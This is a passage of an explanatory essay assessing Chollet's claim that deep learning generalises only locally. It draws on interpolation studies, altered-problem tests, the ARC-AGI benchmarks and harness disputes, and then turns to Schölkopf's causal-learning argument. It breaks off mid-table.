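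Chollet illustrates the formula with points on a line. The training points are −0.75, labelled false, and 0.15, labelled true. The shortest rule that fits them is "true if x is above 0". The next point, −0.1, is labelled true, so the short rule misclassifies it. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one classifies it correctly, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15. He concludes that preparing for an uncertain future can require keeping information that the simplest rule would discard.

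But if the label of −0.1 had been false, the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong. The two training points fit either label, as in the two worlds of Ben-David, Luu and colleagues. The example shows that the simplest rule can fail, but not that longer programs usually do better.

Under the formula, a high exam score may earn the chatbot little credit, because its weights already contain so much relevant information that its priors are large and the developer-aware difficulty of most exam questions is small. Nobody can calculate the score the formula defines, though, because no algorithm can compute H in general. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests, and Chollet followed it in making ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be unfamiliar to every test-taker. He does not claim that his formula gives the only valid definition of intelligence, and he accepts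 that skill is the right thing to measure when the only aim is to perform a known task.

### Continuous maps and discrete rules

Chollet is right that networks are continuous, but continuity alone does not limit them to generalising locally. The rule "multiply by two" is continuous and works for every number, so a learner that fitted it to examples between 0 and 1 would also be right about 1,000. Generalisation is limited in this way only if training allows the network to be wrong outside the data. Training a flexible network usually does allow this, because many different functions fit the same examples.

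Continuity does not rule out discrete logic either. For example, the smooth formula x + y − 2xy correctly computes the rule "exactly one of these two is true" whenever x and y are each 0 or 1. Chollet concedes the general point in the third edition of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, where he compares putting a discrete program into a continuous map to drawing a polynomial through a set of separate points, which can always be done with enough coefficients.

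The difficulty is learning such maps so that they work on new cases. Chollet reports that a network can learn to sort lists of five numbers with a great deal of data, but it still makes occasional mistakes and needs complete retraining for lists of ten. A few lines of ordinary code can sort lists of any length. The most important claim in the 2017 argument is therefore about what training can find, which is harder to prove than a claim about what networks can represent.

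### The dispute over interpolation

People often summarise Chollet's conclusion as saying that networks interpolate between known examples but cannot extrapolate beyond them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that, in one standard sense, networks almost never interpolate.

Their definition uses the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points. If the points were pins in a board, the hull would be the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A prediction is interpolation if the new point lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside.

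A point lies outside the hull if there is some direction in which it is more extreme than every training point. For a single direction chosen beforehand, the chance that a new image is more extreme than all 60,000 i.i.d. training images is 1 in 60,001. But a space with many dimensions has so many directions that nearly every new image is the most extreme in at least one of them. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the hull will contain almost no new points unless the training set has more than about 2^(d/2)/d examples, which is 11 trillion when d is 100.

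*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) noted that generalising in many dimensions requires extrapolation even when the data are i.i.d., because most of the volume lies near the boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, for example, the outermost 5% of the radius contains 99.4% of the volume.

Balestriero and colleagues tested whether more test images fall inside the hull of the training images in a network's internal representation than in raw pixels. They used a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, which represents each image by 512 numbers. They kept a random selection of these numbers and counted the test images that fell inside the hull.

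| Numbers kept | MNIST | CIFAR | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

Networks classify such images very well, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that extrapolation in this sense is not a problem to avoid and is a poor indicator of how well a model generalises.

The usual reply is that the convex hull is the wrong shape for defining interpolation. Manning's *Fundamentals of machine learning*, a publisher's summary of a chapter from Chollet's textbook, attributes deep learning's success to real data lying on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Interpolating then means moving along that surface. For example, suppose a road over a hill joins two towns. The convex hull of the towns is the straight line between them, which runs through the hill and misses every village on the road,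 even though someone driving from one town to the other passes through those villages.

Balestriero and colleagues anticipated this reply. They generated data along a one-dimensional path that winds through many dimensions, and found that the number of points needed for new points to fall inside the convex hull still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the path passed through. This is a good reason not to look for interpolation in the hull of the original space, but it does not affect the idea that networks interpolate along the path.

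Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tried to measure distances along the data manifold. He trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR10 and took the 128 numbers in each network's last hidden layer. A second network, an autoencoder, compressed these to a few numbers and then reconstructed the original 128. When he put the reconstructions back into the first network, eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve its accuracy. In this compressed space, nearly all test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images.

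He then used 16 numbers, which left about half of the test images outside the hull. Distance to the nearest training image predicted the network's mistakes better than whether an image was inside the hull. The network was more likely to be wrong about an image inside the hull but far from any example, and was usually right about one just outside the hull but close to an example. Bonnasse-Gahot says this fits Chollet's idea of local generalisation, and it does, since Chollet's argument concerns how densely the examples lie, not whether they surround the new case.

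This evidence is limited. The networks sort images into only ten classes, and the layer he examined comes just before that decision, so it may need few dimensions simply because there are few classes to separate. Unusual images may also be harder to classify for reasons other than their distance from the training examples. All the test images came from the training distribution, so the study does not show what happens under distribution shift.

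A deeper problem with measuring distance inside the network is that no success could count against Chollet's claim. Bonnasse-Gahot finds that the best models place new images close to the training images in their representations. If a future network handled sketches after seeing only photographs, one could say that it had learned a representation in which sketches are close to photographs, and so had generalised only locally. To be testable, the claim needs a measure of distance that does not depend on how well the network performs.

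### Generating answers step by step

Language models are a stronger challenge to the premise that deep learning is a single continuous map. They generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network calculates a probability for each possible next token, the program picks one and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Each run is a continuous map, but choosing a token is a discrete step, and the text serves as memory for the next run.

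According to *Deep Learning with Python*, a network trained to add on hundreds of thousands of sums gets most new ones right but keeps making mistakes, because it guesses the total by interpolating between sums it has seen. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so the training examples are sparse. If the model instead writes out the working one column at a time, each step combines two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. There are only 200 different steps, so a modest training set can contain each of them many times. With the steps sampled this densely, the model can add numbers of any length, including lengths that never appeared in training.

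In principle, then, a system that generalises only locally at each step can solve problems far from its training examples. It still has to pick the right digits out of a long text, and even rare errors add up over many steps. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it would add two 1,000-digit numbers correctly only about 37% of the time. It also has to choose the right steps, and for an unfamiliar problem nobody has shown it the method.

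Chollet accepts part of this in his textbook. He describes recurrent networks, an older design that applies the same layers repeatedly, as geometric transformations inside a loop. He says they have "slightly fewer limitations" than a single pass but are still very limited, partly because they carry information from step to step as points in a continuous space. This objection does not apply in the same way to a model that writes its intermediate results as text.

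In-context learning is when a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Given "3 → 10, 5 → 16, 8 → ?", it may answer 25. Chollet says that models do this by retrieving and reapplying functions they memorised in training.

A single pass through the network can do this, so in-context learning does not escape the premise of a continuous map. But it shows that the premise restricts networks less than it seems to. Consider the formula

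$$y_1+(x-x_1)\,\frac{y_2-y_1}{x_2-x_1},$$

which draws a straight line through two examples and reads off the answer for x. The formula never changes, and it is continuous as long as the two examples have different inputs. Yet it gives the right answer for every straight-line rule, including rules that nobody used in training. A network could likewise contain a fixed procedure for learning from the prompt. One could still call using it retrieval, but retrieving a general method does much more than retrieving an answer.

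Chollet's examples show that models sometimes retrieve an answer when they should calculate it, but not that they always do. For example, for some months after its release, ChatGPT said that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because a trick question in which both weigh one kilo is common on the web.

### Product descriptions and codebases

As part of his 2017 argument, Chollet predicted on the Keras blog that nobody could train a deep learning model to read a description of a software product and generate the codebase. He wrote that this would be true even with a dataset of hundreds of thousands, or even millions, of descriptions, each paired with the source code that engineers had written to match. He made the same prediction about anything else that requires reasoning, "no matter how much data" the model received.

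By 2026, coding agents could turn a written description into working software, although large products still needed engineers to direct and check the work. These agents are language models that write files, run the program, read the error messages and revise the code.

In Chollet's defence, he was writing about a model that reads a description and outputs code, whereas an agent works in a loop and uses ordinary software to test its attempts. But he also made the broader claim that deep learning models could not program, and a deep learning model writes the agent's code.

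The failure weakens the premise that most programs are not learnable, or at least what Chollet inferred from it. Limits on what a network can compute by itself do not limit the programs it can write. A network of reasonable size may well be unable to sort lists of every length in a single pass, but it can write a sorting program in a few lines of text, which the computer then runs exactly on lists of any length.

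Coding agents are consistent with Chollet's premise of continuity, because the network inside an agent is still a continuous map. They are also consistent with his premise of dense sampling, because programmers have published an enormous amount of code. A request for a booking website resembles thousands of existing projects, so an agent could succeed at it by local generalisation alone.

By 2019, Chollet had dropped the strongest part of the claim. He wrote that deep learning models can reach any level of skill at any task given a dense enough sampling, which implies that enough code should produce skill at programming. The agents therefore contradict his 2017 claim but not his 2019 view, since by then he doubted only that anyone could collect enough data for the most valuable tasks.

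### The position in the current textbook

The third edition of *Deep Learning with Python* keeps the moon rocket example and much of the 2017 wording, but its chapter on deep learning's limits replaces the codebase example with addition and sorting. Chollet now describes a trained model as an "interpolative database" whose contents are frozen when training ends. A prompt works as an address in this database, which would explain why rewording a question can change the answer. He holds that a language model's success depends on how familiar a problem is, not how complex.

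Chollet gives little weight to developers' repairs. They fixed the question about steel and feathers, but he says they did so by special-casing it, and that more than 25,000 people work full time reviewing such failures and supplying better answers. In the terms he used in 2019, the developers are "buying" skill one question at a time.

The main change is an exception for what he calls test-time adaptation, in which a system searches for a solution or adjusts its weights while working on the problem. He counts step-by-step reasoning as a form of this search. He says that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from December 2024, was the first AI model to show signs of "genuine fluid intelligence", the ability to handle problems for which it had no ready method, though it used a very large amount of computing.

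This is a substantial concession, because o3 is built on a language model. Chollet has narrowed his claim from deep learning as a whole, in 2017, to models that answer from fixed weights without searching. He presents the two as the same position, on the grounds that search supplies what he had always said was missing. That is fair about adaptation, but in 2017 he expected reasoning to require a move away from input-to-output mappings, and o3 reasons by applying one such mapping repeatedly.

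Chollet recommends program synthesis, in which a computer searches through possible programs for one that fits a few examples. Trying every program would take far too long, so he proposes using a deep learning model to guide the search. Coding agents that draft, run and revise a program already work in a similar way.

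## How the claim of local generalisation has fared in tests of novelty

Chollet claims that deep learning generalises only locally. To test this, researchers need tasks that are new to a model, which are hard to find when it has trained on much of the web. Some researchers have altered well-known problems or trained small models on data they control. Chollet and his colleagues have invented new puzzles and kept some of them secret.

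### Altered arithmetic problems

GSM8K is a collection of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, on which the best language models scored very highly by 2024. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 of these problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. A model that has learned the method should do about equally well on every version. Changing the names made little difference, but every model's accuracy fell when the numbers changed.

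Another test added an irrelevant clause. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Such clauses cut accuracy by up to 65%.

The results have other possible explanations. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and the strongest models lost little accuracy when only the numbers changed. A reader might also take the remark about small kiwis as a hint to leave them out, so a fair comparison would need people's scores on the same problems. The models tested date from 2024, and later ones are much better at mathematics. But a model that can solve hard problems may still be misled by an irrelevant clause in an easy one, so only repeating the test on current models would show whether the effect persists.

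### Step-by-step reasoning in small models

For *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on strings of letters, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. One operation on these strings replaced each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so that A became N. Another shifted the letters' positions within the string. The models learned to apply two operations in turn and write out the intermediate result, a simple form of step-by-step reasoning.

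The models were almost perfect on new strings when the pair of operations was familiar, but they nearly always failed when the pair was new and did badly on strings of a different length. A little further training on the new kind of problem quickly fixed the failures. Zhao and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is a mirage that disappears outside the training distribution.

The models generalised only locally, but their training made broader generalisation unlikely. If every training string has the same length, the data fit a rule for that length as well as a rule for all lengths. Some tests used an operation that was absent from training, and no learner could have known what it did. A large language model is trained on thousands of procedures in many combinations, so it may have learned how to combine them in general. The experiment shows that writing out the steps is not enough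 to make a narrowly trained model generalise beyond its data, but it provides little evidence about how far a broadly trained model can generalise.

### Typos and a model's internal features

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) look for the limits of generalisation inside the network. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a language model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. They expect unfamiliar text to need more features, or to leave a larger error when the autoencoder reconstructs the original numbers. Their "energy score" combines the two:

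$$F(x)=\frac{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{s}+\sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here x stands for the model's internal numbers, x̂ for the reconstruction, and s for the median reconstruction error on the autoencoder's training data. The strength of feature i is z_i, and p_i is the share of training examples on which it was active. A feature that was active on half the training examples adds nothing to the score, while one that was active on 1% of them adds 4.6 times its strength.

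Suresh and colleagues first trained a small model on simple stories without typos, so any typo would be new to it. When they put a typo in every word, representing the model's internal activations took nearly 30% more features. They then added typos to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Model | No typos | Typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
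| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

The reasoning model, GPT-5-thinking-nano, lost the least, but its score still fell by almost five points, even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typos. The drops were similar but somewhat smaller on a version of the exam designed to exclude questions that models might have memorised.

Surprisingly, GPT-4o mini lost 7 points when just 5% of words had typos and only another 6 when the share rose to 75%, so the number of typos explains little of the loss. Misspelled questions also may not be out-of-distribution for models trained on the web, which is full of misspellings. The extra features that Suresh and colleagues call spurious might simply represent the typos.

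They also tried to reduce the effect of shift. They fine-tuned Llama so that its features for passages containing speech-recognition errors moved towards its usual features for clean text. Accuracy on questions about the faulty transcripts rose from 49.5% to 58.3%. However, accuracy on the clean passages also rose, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so the gap shrank only from 10.5 points to 9.6. Most of the gain seems to have come from Llama getting better at the task in general.

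All these questions were of a familiar kind, with only the wording changed, and the newest model tested was a small one from 2025. Finding out whether the strongest models can handle a new task requires a different kind of test.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019, along with his definition of intelligence. As Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025*, each task shows typically three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, and is allowed two attempts. In one task, the solver must fill the blank cells in a four-by-four grid so that each row and column contains four different colours.

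Every task has a different rule, so memorising the answers to old tasks does not help with new ones. The rules require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as that objects persist and can be counted, which children have by about the age of four. The official test tasks are secret. "Novel" here means only that nobody tells the solver the rule. The rule itself may have appeared elsewhere, and anyone who does sudoku will recognise the one in the four-colour task.

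ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format of the first version but uses rules with more steps. In one public task, the solver has to colour larger shapes by their number of holes, using a key that gives a colour for each number. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a task from the first version and about 300 seconds to solve one from the second.

| Version | System | Score |
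|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 (2020) | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o (2024) | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 (December 2024) | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 with 172 times the computing | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro (late 2025) | 31% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 90.4% |

The early scores come from a statement by Chollet that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced, and the Opus 5 scores come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On the second version, o3's score fell to 3%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

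### Adapting at test time

Between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, developers greatly increased the size of their models and training sets, but scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0% to 5%. The still larger GPT-4.5 reached about 10%, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*. This supports Chollet's view that training on more text does not by itself enable models to solve new problems. Chollet co-founded the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation to run these tests. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that language models without test-time adaptation still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

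The rise came from systems that do more work on each problem before answering. OpenAI's o3 writes a long chain of reasoning, in which it can propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another. Chollet called its result a "surprising and important step-function increase" in what AI could do. But OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, so their format was not new to it.

Another method, test-time training, fine-tunes the network on each new puzzle's own example pairs, so that the weights come to represent a program for solving that puzzle. In 2024, this method reached 53.5% on the secret tasks of the first version. The winners of the 2025 competition combined test-time training with large amounts of artificial training data and scored 24% on the second version, using a model with four billion weights.

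Chollet and colleagues use the name "refinement loop" for any procedure that repeatedly improves a candidate solution using feedback. The company Poetiq built one around Gemini 3 Pro. The loop raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31.

CompressARC is the most relevant of these systems to Chollet's original argument that deep learning needs a dense sampling of examples. It has only 76,000 weights and is not pretrained. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and uses gradient descent to find the shortest description of that puzzle's grids, which takes about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, although each puzzle provides only a handful of grids, far fewer than a dense sample. Its designers made up for some of the missing data by building symmetries of the puzzles into the network,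 which Chollet's 2019 formula counts as prior knowledge. Even so, gradient descent used very few examples to find rules that worked on new grids.

### Training aimed at the format

Systems can also do well on ARC-AGI if training has made its tasks familiar. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a method a developer could use, in which a model generates new puzzles in the same format and tries to solve them. A program checks the answers, and the model trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, enough to sample the possible tasks densely. Solving the secret tasks would then be local generalisation, even though none of them had appeared in training.

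Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. Their evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC-AGI stores its colours as numbers, and the model correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test.

This shows that the model had trained on ARC-AGI data, but not necessarily that anyone trained it on millions of artificial puzzles, because the public tasks and their colours have been on the web since 2019. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how much such training raised the scores. They also report that Gemini 3 Pro solved the four-colour task with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think used 138,000. Gemini 3 Pro therefore needed hardly any search to find the rule, which also suggests familiarity.

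### Games without instructions

For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the foundation replaced the grids with small video games. The player sees a board of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions or explanation of how to win. In the game tu93, for example, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols.

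To keep the games novel, the designers avoided resemblances to existing games and left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also compared the games with one another, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs together. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately out-of-distribution, with rules that overlap little with those of the public games.

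Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished it. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that every game had people who solved it, though a typical person might not solve them all.

The score depends on how few actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, the model scores

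$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a small bonus for beating the baseline. Twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would get about 63%, so a score of 63% does not mean that it failed at a third of the games.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the baseline was originally the second-best of ten players. The foundation later switched to roughly the median of those who finished the level, which is easier to match. On the revised scale, the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

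Scores then rose quickly. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In July 2026, Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it.

### The dispute over harnesses

That surrounding software, called a harness, determines which tools a model can use and what it can remember from one move to the next. The foundation at first allowed no custom harnesses on its official leaderboard, because people can write the solution to a game into the harness. In the foundation's own trials, a harness that researchers had built with a few public games in mind raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

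The foundation's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. After each move, it discards the model's private reasoning and keeps only the notes the model wrote in its reply. OpenAI objected in July 2026, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. The two settings keep the model's reasoning between moves and summarise a long history instead of cutting it off. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. This is almost five times the official 7.8%, not the tripling in OpenAI's title, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.

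Chollet replied that harnesses containing knowledge of the benchmark were unacceptable, but general settings available to every customer were fair if testers reported them clearly. When Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it both ways and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses OpenAI's features for keeping reasoning and compressing history.

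| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two used different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. But her headline goes too far, because the harness alone cannot explain Astra's 99.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with much the same help.

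The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies' models, since each gets the same interface. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a related complaint that rival developers cannot use OpenAI's adapter. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. The foundation nevertheless believes that a future general intelligence should manage with notes alone.

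The dispute also affects how to read the March scores. Some of the failure probably came from making the models work out the game again after every move, though many people took results below 1% as a sign that language models could not cope with novelty.

### Adaptation or a wider distribution

One reading of Astra's score is that the model adapts to new problems. OpenAI could not have prepared it for the rules of the private games, unless they leaked, and playing the games consists mostly of finding those rules. Astra also found them efficiently. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Before the launch, the foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than models, even those that could finish the games.

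Astra's notes suggest how it did this. It wrote down the objects, their positions and the rules in a compact code it made up for each game. In a separate test, the foundation let it write and run programs. For the maze game tu93, it wrote a program to find a route, then others for combat and the movements of patrols. It also wrote one to compare its predictions with what happened, which would be unnecessary if it were only looking up stored answers.

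The comparison with people is less favourable to Astra than it looks. The foundation paid participants $5 for each game they completed, so they had a reason to finish quickly but little reason to save moves, since an extra move takes a person very little time. Counting actions also ignores prior knowledge, which Chollet's 2019 formula includes. Astra was also more expensive. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while participants received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus the $5 bonus for each one they completed.

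The other reading is that developers widened the known distribution until it included games like these. The format was public from March 2026, and anyone could make similar games for training. In July, The Decoder noted that Anthropic had developed Opus 5 after the format became public and had not explained the model's improvement. It also reported that on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than on ARC-AGI-3 and was statistically level with two other models. In a Witness game with common rules, Opus 5's output included the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

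As Ning says, this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, because a player who knows the rules before moving has probably met something similar. However, his test cannot show what data Anthropic used, and a result from one or two games could be chance. The result also concerns Opus 5, which scored less than half as much as Astra on the standard harness.

Astra's scores with reasoning effort set to "none" fit either reading. Chollet had exempted systems that search for a solution while working on a problem from his claim. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% with almost no room for such a search before each move. It may have known this kind of game so well that it needed little search, or it may have learned the rules in context from the record of its earlier moves.

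Both readings are probably partly right. Training on similar games would make the genre familiar and teach useful habits, such as testing each key once. It would not reveal the rules of a particular private game, and Astra worked those out in fewer moves than most of the people who finished. Calling this local generalisation would require treating every possible turn-based grid game as a single known distribution, and then no success could count against the claim. Astra's result fits Chollet's definition of broad generalisation better, although the category of tasks is narrow. The games are small and fully predictable, with fixed goals, so success at them is weak evidence about less orderly problems.

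### What Chollet said before and after

In late 2025, Chollet wrote in the abstract of a talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, that "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization." Astra's results do not contradict this claim, because pretraining is only the first stage of a language model's training. Astra was later trained in reasoning as well, and it worked through each game step by step.

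In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues made the stronger claim that the performance of reasoning systems remained "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that these systems reason well only in fields their training covered. They said human reasoning has no such limit. Astra's success in games with unfamiliar rules makes their claim about reasoning systems harder to maintain, although training on similar games would count as coverage.

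After Astra's release, users in a Hacker News discussion begun by intenex pasted remarks attributed to Chollet. He had expected a leading model to master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, depending on how directly developers targeted it. It took six months, "about 2x faster than I anticipated". He also said that the new models would challenge views of AI that people had formed from earlier ones. In February, he had predicted that scores would rise fast if the big laboratories targeted the benchmark, so he would not have taken a high score alone as proof of general intelligence. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported that he had also brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence, but the pasted remarks concern only the benchmark and the speed of progress.

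In an analysis of Astra that Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. It cites the games' narrow scope as a reason for caution and is now considering tests of open-ended innovation.

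## Schölkopf's argument that i.i.d. data lack causal information

Schölkopf argues that generalising beyond the training distribution requires knowing what causes what, and that i.i.d. data alone cannot supply this knowledge. A player of ARC-AGI-3 can learn what a key does by pressing it and watching the board, but a network trained on a fixed collection of photographs gets only a record of which images and labels occurred together. Schölkopf traces much of machine learning's trouble with distribution shift to this limitation.

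### The laptop and the rucksack

Schölkopf gives the example of Alice, who is looking for a laptop rucksack in a web shop. The shop recommends a laptop to go with it. This is odd, because if she wants the rucksack, she probably already has a laptop.

Suppose the shop has 1,000 customers.

| | Bought a rucksack | Bought no rucksack |
|---|---|---|
| Own a laptop | 90 | 360 |
| Own no laptop | 10 | 540 |

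Among rucksack buyers, 90% own a laptop, compared with 45% of all customers. The association is strong, but it has no direction. The mutual information, which measures how much learning one fact reduces uncertainty about the other, is about 0.07 bits whichever of the two is learned first.

The direction of causation matters when the shop intervenes. If it gave laptops to randomly chosen customers who had none, about 20% of them would buy a rucksack, compared with 2% without the gift, assuming that nothing else links the two purchases. If it gave rucksacks to randomly chosen customers, the share who own a laptop would stay at 45%.

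The example is less decisive than it looks, because a shop that recorded the order of purchases could stop recommending laptops without knowing anything about causes. It could simply notice that people who search for a rucksack seldom buy a laptop next. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that time order may provide information about causes. But even a complete record of past purchases would not show whether a recommendation changes what people buy or only reaches people who would have bought the item anyway.

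### Interventions and structural causal models

Giving away laptops is an intervention, an action that sets a variable. Seeing open umbrellas is good evidence of rain, but closing them doesn't stop the rain. To distinguish intervening from observing, the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation P(Y|do(X = x)) for the distribution of Y after someone sets X to x. The ordinary P(Y|X = x) is the distribution of Y among cases where X is observed to be x.

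A structural causal model makes it possible to calculate both. It has one equation for each variable,

$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i,\,U_i),$$

where PA_i stands for the direct causes of X_i, and U_i is a noise term for everything the model leaves out. The noise terms are independent of one another. The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so one cannot turn the equation round as in ordinary algebra. To work out the effect of do(X_i = x), one deletes the equation for X_i, puts X_i := x in its place, and leaves the other equations alone. In the shop, one equation produces laptop ownership and another produces rucksack purchases from laptop ownership. Giving away rucksacks replaces the second equation, so laptop ownership stays the same.

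According to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle, if two variables are statistically dependent, some variable influences both and explains the dependence. The dependence disappears among cases where that variable has the same value. The common cause may be one of the two variables itself. For example, European regions with more storks have more births. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or something else, such as economic development, might affect both. Counts of storks and births fit all three explanations equally well.

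The principle needs an exception for selected data. If a hospital admits only people with at least one of two unrelated diseases, any patient without the first must have the second. The diseases are then associated among the patients, although neither causes the other and they have no common cause.

Schölkopf and a group of astronomers applied the same idea to data from NASA's Kepler telescope, which detected planets from the slight dimming of a star as a planet passes in front of it. Stars light years apart showed some of the same fluctuations in brightness. The stars could not have affected each other, so the common cause had to be the telescope. The team removed the telescope's influence by predicting each star's brightness from that of other stars and subtracting the prediction. This led to 36 candidate planets, 21 of which astronomers later validated.

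### What each kind of model can answer

Schölkopf adapted the following table from a book he wrote with Jonas Peters and Dominik Janzing. A mechanistic model is usually a set of differential equations, as in physics. A causal graphical model has the arrows and probabilities of a structural causal model, but not its equations or noise terms.

| What the model can do | Statistical | Causal graphical | Structural causal | Mechanistic |
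|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict i.i.d. cases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predict after a shift or an intervention | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answer counterfactual questions | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give insight into the physics | No | ? | ? | Yes |
| Be learned from data | Yes | ? | ? | ? |

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From statistical to causal learning*, give an example in which Y := 3X + U, where U is noise with mean 0. If X was 2 and Y was 6.5, the noise must have been 0.5, so Y would have been 3.5 if X had been 1. In a new case the noise is unknown, so someone who sets X to 1 can only expect Y to be 3 on average.

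The table's "no" for statistical models under shift is too blunt, because CLIP is a statistical model and it coped well with several shifts. The "no" is partly justified, since a joint distribution does not determine what will happen after a change. A statistical model that succeeds has benefited from something else, such as varied training data or a relation that happened to stay the same. The "yes" for causal models holds only if the model is correct and its user knows which equations have changed.

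### Two models with the same data

Two small models show why no amount of i.i.d. data can supply the missing causal information. All variables in both models are Gaussian (they follow a bell curve) with mean zero.

In model A, X causes Y. X has variance 1, and Y := X + V, where the noise V also has variance 1. In model B, Y causes X. Y has variance 2, and X := Y/2 + W, where W has variance ½.

| | Model A | Model B |
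|---|---|---|
| Variance of X | 1 | 2/4 + ½ = 1 |
| Variance of Y | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
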